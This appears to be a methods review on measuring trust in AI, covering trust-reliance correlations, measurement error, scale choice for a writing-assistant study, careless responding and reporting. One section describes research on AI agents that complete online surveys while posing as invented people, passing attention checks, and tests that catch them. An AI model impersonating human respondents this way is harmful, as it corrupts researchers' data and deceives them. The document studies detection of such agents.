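Reviews of older automation find a weaker link still. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between trust ratings and how much people used or followed a system, none of which was a modern chatbot. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The evidence is uneven, because some of the correlations come from the same people and the highest comes from a study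 of six participants.

The published version of *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reports a further analysis of experiments, which found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on it. Trust ratings can therefore show that people have noticed an improvement before their behavior changes much.

Patton suggests that how often people look at a system may be a better behavioural sign of trust than how often they use it. People who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only three correlations in two studies, with 41 people in total.

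### Why a good scale may predict little

People sometimes don't have time to use a system they trust, or have to use one they distrust. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's argument that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping.

Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking an AI's output against the consequences of a mistake. Someone may carefully read an AI's draft of an email to their boss but accept its judgment of whether a tweet sounds cheerful, even if they trust the AI equally on both tasks.

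Reliance on an AI also depends on the alternative. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students criticised AI for made-up facts and weak mathematics but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, which the researchers attributed to social barriers to asking a person. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. Someone who rates the AI 5 out of 7 and their own ability 6 may sensibly do the work alone.

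Even a strong link can look weak when researchers measure behaviour badly. The correlation they observe is roughly:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale × reliability of behaviour measure)**

A single decision is an unreliable measure of how much someone generally relies on an AI, and unreliable measures lower the observed correlation between a scale and behaviour. For example, if the true correlation is 0.60, the scale's reliability is 0.90 and the behaviour measure's is 0.30, the observed correlation is only 0.31. This may be one reason why Kopka and colleagues, who observed one decision per person, found a weaker link than Irons and colleagues, who observed 15.

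Researchers can also measure the wrong behaviour. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a ten-item score for trust in AI was unrelated to how far people "adhered" to a face-recognition system. But the adherence score was based on how much the system improved people's accuracy, so someone who followed all its mistakes would have a low score even though they relied on it completely.

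### What use is a trust score that predicts nothing?

Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and that researchers should measure this through behaviour. For example, a hospital can test whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes by giving them cases where the AI is wrong. A trust score adds little to the results of such a test, and could mislead if used in its place. S-TIAS scores predict people's stated intentions well, but those intentions don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately either.

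Patton replies that trust matters even when it doesn't change how much people use a system. Operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and keep watching it, which takes attention away from their other tasks.

That is a good reason to measure trust, but it is also a prediction that researchers should test. If people with low trust scores were no more likely to feel stressed, do extra checking, or quit the system when free to do so, it would be hard to say how the scores were useful. A trust score doesn't have to predict every kind of reliance, but it should predict something besides answers to other questionnaires.

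### Keeping trust, reliance and dependency apart

Verí's review of 24 studies recommends separate measures for three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Trust** is an attitude, which the TIAS and S-TIAS measure.
- **Reliance** concerns how people divide the work between themselves and the AI. A questionnaire by Hou and colleagues distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use.
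- **Dependency** is a harmful pattern of use. The Generative AI Dependency Scale covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences, and withdrawal when it is unavailable.

Combining trust, reliance and dependence into one score would hide differences between users. A translator who uses AI for every first draft relies on it heavily, but she isn't dependent in this sense if she checks each line and can work without it. A student may distrust a chatbot and still feel unable to start an essay without one.

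Verí sorted the questionnaires alone, and the case for separating them is based mostly on their definitions and content. Giving all three to the same people and calculating the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) would test more directly whether they measure different things. Hou and colleagues' questionnaire relies on what people say they did, so it can't replace a count of their decisions.

Questionnaires can predict such decisions, though. Verí describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which Lau and colleagues developed in six studies with 1,341 people. Its 13 items cover whether people verify what an AI tells them, want to understand it, and reflect on their use of it. People with higher scores were better at telling true claims from false ones in a fact-checking task with a GPT model. Items about checking may predict error detection better than items about trust, because people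 catch errors by checking.

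## How should a study choose, time and report its scales?

Suppose a company has a writing assistant that helps only when users ask, and is considering a version that also suggests edits while they type. The company wants to know which version users trust more, which makes writing less demanding, and which is the better partner.

A study could have 130 people write two letters each, one with an assistant that makes suggestions only on request and one with a proactive version that also makes unrequested suggestions. Both versions use the same language model, so they differ in nothing else. Half the participants start with each version, and each topic appears equally often with both. Otherwise, practice, tiredness or an easy topic could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

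### Matching the instrument to the question

| Question | Instrument | Why it fits | When another would be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people feel they can depend on the assistant? | S-TIAS (3 items) | Its developers tested the items with "the AI assistant" | If one version might seem dishonest, for example by promoting sponsors: the full TIAS, with separate trust and distrust scores |
| Do the suggestions save effort or annoy people? | NASA-TLX (6 items, unweighted) | It has separate ratings for effort and frustration | If the assistant should teach people to write: a cognitive load questionnaire |
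| Is the assistant a good partner on this letter? | PCS (14 items) | It covers a single task, including whether people could influence what the AI did | If people use the assistant for months: the TPS as well |

The short form of the TIAS is the better choice here, even though more researchers use the full scale. The full scale's nine extra items would take time to answer after each letter, and one is about whether the system is "underhanded", which few people will wonder about when it suggests a comma.

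None of the three instruments covers whether suggestions come at a good moment, which may matter most for the proactive version. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, includes the items "Suggestions were provided at appropriate moments during writing" and "I felt in control of when and how the assistant intervened". The company could add both and report them separately from the PCS. It should change the response options, though, because the study's ran from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", which doesn't suit statements that people can only agree or disagree with.

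Researchers using the NASA-TLX also have to decide whether to collect weights. In the small survey by Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, people took a median of 81 seconds to give the six ratings alone and 156 seconds with the weights. Among the seven people who worked one by one through the 15 pairwise choices that set the weights, the average score was 65 with the weights and 52 without them, so researchers have to report which score they used.

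*To Believe or Not To Believe* left out physical and temporal demand as irrelevant to its task. Physical demand hardly matters when writing a letter either, but keeping it adds only one rating and makes the average easier to compare with other studies. Temporal demand could well matter if suggestions keep appearing.

Ratings don't measure whether people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, so the assistant should also log what participants do with each suggestion, including a few that are deliberately wrong.

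### How precise is a score?

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between a person's score and the score they would get without random error. McGrath and colleagues found a reliability of 0.94 for the full TIAS, and scores for their phone-plan assistant had a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.2. That gives:

**SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 1.2 × √0.06 = 0.29**

A change has more error than a single score, because both the first and the second rating contain some. The typical error in a change is 0.29 × √2 = 0.42 points. Random error alone stays within 1.96 times that amount in 95% of cases:

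**1.96 × 0.42 = 0.8 points**

If someone's trust score falls from 5.2 to 4.8, their trust may not have changed. For the S-TIAS, with the same SD and a reliability of 0.92, a change must exceed about 0.9 points to be distinguishable from measurement error. Such thresholds are probably too low, because a reliability estimate from one sitting doesn't account for changes in mood from one hour to the next.

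Group averages are much more precise, because one person's error upwards tends to cancel out another's error downwards. Across 130 people, the typical error in the average change shrinks from 0.42 to 0.42/√130 = 0.04 points. What limits the comparison is that people really do differ in which version they prefer. If the individual differences between the two ratings have an SD of 1.2, the standard error of the average difference is:

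**1.2 / √130 = 0.11**

The company could then estimate the average difference to within about 0.2 points, and would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. If each person used only one version, the company would need about 500 people to have the same chance.

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an essay with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and rate their trust in it on a single seven-point item before each new prompt. They calculated that one person's rating had to change by about 2 points to exceed measurement error, but they could clearly detect an average rise of 0.11 points per prompt.

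They also used the 2-point threshold to group people, and found that trust rose mainly among those who started with less of it. The method partly guarantees this result, because someone who starts at 6 or 7 has no room to rise by 2 points.

### When to ask

Participants should rate each version right after using it, as in the chatbot study by Attig and colleagues, so that their judgements of the two versions don't merge. A final question about which version they would keep is still useful because it requires a direct comparison.

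With the two extra items, each person gives 25 ratings per version and 50 in total. Alternating the order of the versions spreads fatigue evenly between them, but tired people still give noisier answers. It makes sense to put the workload items first, while people still remember the effort.

A rating after each letter can't show when trust changed. The S-TIAS is short enough to repeat during the task, but even one question can interrupt people's work. Park and colleagues locked the text editor until people had rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in writing the essay alone. Afterwards, 77% said the ratings had not affected how they used the AI, while 19% said they had been distracted or made more mindful of their choices. The true effect could be larger, because people may not notice that a question has changed their behaviour, for example if having to state their trust five times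 leads them to check the AI's work more carefully.

The form also displayed each person's previous rating. This helps people judge whether their trust has changed, but may encourage them to repeat the last number. The first question was about trust in language models for academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this model and this essay, so part of any change after the first rating could come from the new wording.

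To test whether asking people about trust during a task changes their trust, researchers can randomly assign half the participants to answer during the task, then compare the two halves' final ratings and behaviour. With 65 people in each half, though, they would probably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more. The company mainly wants to know which version people prefer overall, so it doesn't need ratings in the middle of a letter.

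### Careless answers

Some people click through a questionnaire without reading it. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 students in Turkey a 36-item questionnaire on sustainable development. An extra item told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 (11%) chose something else. Most estimates of careless responding in typical research samples are between 8% and 12%.

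All six reverse-worded items were among the ten that careless answers affected most. Ertuna and colleagues also cite simulations in which factor analysis found a false second factor when 10% of people answered such items carelessly. The same may have happened with the TIAS.

The S-TIAS and PCS avoid this problem because all their items are positive, but this makes someone who chooses 6 every time look like a very satisfied user. The company should include an item such as "Please choose 2 here" in each round of questions. The item shouldn't ask for the middle option, as the Turkish questionnaire did, because people who choose the middle every time would pass.

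Attentive people sometimes slip too, and in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik points out that a brief lapse doesn't make all of someone's data bad. A fairer rule is to exclude people only if they show at least two warning signs, such as a failed check and an impossibly fast time. The company should set this rule before it sees the results.

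Participants who carelessly rate both versions the same reduce the measured difference. If 11% of participants do this, a true difference of 0.30 shrinks to 0.27. This loss is tolerable, and much less worrying than answers that favour one version.

### Surveys that an AI fills in

Consistent, sensible answers are no longer good evidence that an attentive person gave them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person, with simulated mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and handled reverse-worded items correctly. Its answers to one personality scale had an alpha of 0.99, so a high alpha can't show that the respondents were human.

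Three studies estimated how often survey answers come from AI, and all found by far the highest rates on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) checked surveys from July and August 2025 for signs that people had pasted in a chatbot's answers. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used five tests, including typing patterns and hidden instructions that only an AI would read. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports an automated check of 5,200 respondents.

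| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use a chatbot for a written answer | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |

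The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents sent by someone to a single survey, and agents that maintain an account on a survey platform without human involvement. The last kind is the hardest to run. Zhang and colleagues' tests can also flag people who look up or paste answers, and 2.4% of the people they tested in person failed.

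Survey companies have a stake in this debate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study with the lowest rates and supplied the study's detection tool. The tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed test surveys, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. Two people who co-wrote the reply to Westwood work for Prolific or used to advise it.

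Still, Zhang and colleagues' independent tests also suggest that agents are uncommon on the better platforms. The tests caught every agent that outside experts had designed without seeing the survey. One agent, whose designer knew the tests, escaped detection, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete, for a payment of $1. That time and expense could fall quickly. For now, differences between platforms in how carefully people answer seem to matter more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that these differences had an effect several times larger than that of agents or chatbot help.

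There is less evidence on how AI use affects rating scales. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other people. But their figures imply that about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so the comparison was largely between two platforms. Suspected users also did worse on an easy comprehension question that the chatbots answered correctly. They may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

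Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. AI users have a reason to answer this question differently, so the distortion may be smaller on other topics.

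AI agents answering surveys probably had little effect on the older validation studies of trust scales. McGrath and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and Xu and Malkin still found no agents operating a web browser in the summer of 2025. Careless human respondents have always been a problem, and new validation studies have to check for both them and agents.

### Protecting the writing study

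In a writing study, participants may use their favourite chatbot instead of the assistant being studied, and then rate an assistant they have hardly used. Software that detects AI-written text can't reveal this, because honest participants will also hand in letters with AI-written sentences. Such detectors can also fail elsewhere. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that they did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person.

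The company should instead record when people paste in text from outside the study. Asking them whether they used AI is not enough. Xu and Malkin's checks flagged about five of their 150 Prolific participants, none of whom admitted it. Disabling copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

A few agents could matter a lot if they guess what the researchers hope to find, which Westwood showed is possible. Suppose eight of the 130 participants are agents, and each rates the proactive version 2 points higher:

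**8 × 2 / 130 = 0.12 points**

That is two-fifths of the difference the study is designed to detect. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as the highest risk and supervised studies as lower risk. The study has only 130 participants, so the company could invite them to a supervised room. If it has to recruit online, it should choose a platform with low failure rates, use several tests, and publish the results with and without the flagged participants.

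### Analysing the ratings

As with the NASA-TLX, an average treats the steps between response options as equal. This matters most for single items, as *MindCopilot* shows by publishing all its ratings. Thirty people rated their sense of control with a version in which the user starts each exchange:

| Very bad | Bad | Slightly bad | Moderate | Slightly good | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
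| 1 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average is 3.1, or "slightly bad", which only four people chose. Most chose "bad" or "moderate", so the average describes few of them well.

For single items, the company should show the whole distribution and use an ordinal model, which doesn't assume equal steps between response options. Averages are usually safe for scores based on several items, such as the PCS. If an ordinal analysis of the PCS items leads to a different conclusion than the averages do, the paper should report both analyses.

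The analysis also has to account for each person rating both versions, because the study has 260 sets of ratings but only 130 people. The simplest method is to subtract each person's rating of one version from their rating of the other and analyse the differences. With more than two ratings per person, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, as Park and colleagues did, which allows for differences in where people start and how fast they change.

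Whether to use a total score or its parts depends on the research question. In Heron and Lau's robot study, breakdowns in conversation affected the emotional side of trust more than judgements of reliability, so a change in the total could mainly reflect feelings. The company has reason to look at effort and frustration separately, because the proactive version could reduce one and increase the other. It should also check whether the PCS items still form a coherent scale for that version, since they fitted poorly for a chatbot that added sources unprompted.

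Each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

**1 − 0.95³ = 14%**

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) compares three search systems on each of six workload items, which makes 18 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 60%, though it is lower for related items. Both AI systems did significantly better than Google Search on four of the six items, which is much harder to attribute to chance than a single difference.

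The company should name its three main comparisons in advance: the S-TIAS average, the NASA-TLX average and the PCS average. It should then use Holm's method to correct for testing all three. Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for workload, 0.030 for collaboration and 0.20 for trust. The smallest has to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next below 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the last below 0.05. Workload passes but collaboration fails, so the procedure stops before trust is tested. The company can use everything else, including effort, frustration and the two extra items, to find ideas for the next study.

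### What to report

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* also shows how easily readers can misread a score. One of its AI systems got the "highest ratings for mental demand", which sounds like the heaviest workload. In that study, however, higher ratings are better. A paper can prevent such misunderstandings, and let others check and reuse its measurements, by reporting:

- **Items:** the exact wording, language and response options, with every change to the original and the reason for it.
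- **Scoring:** which end of each scale is good, which items the researchers reversed, and how they combined the ratings.
- **Timing:** what people had done before each rating, the order of the questionnaires, and which AI model they used on which dates.
- **Participants:** where and when the researchers recruited them, what they paid, how many people each check excluded, and whether the results change when those people are included.
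- **Quality of the scores:** reliability in this sample, and a check of the factor structure if the sample is large enough.
- **Results:** averages, standard deviations and distributions for each version, and the correlation between each person's two scores, which others need to work out how precise the comparison is.
- **Comparisons:** every scale and test, including those that found nothing, and which ones the researchers had planned.
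- **Data:** anonymous answers to each item, so that others can try a different way of scoring.
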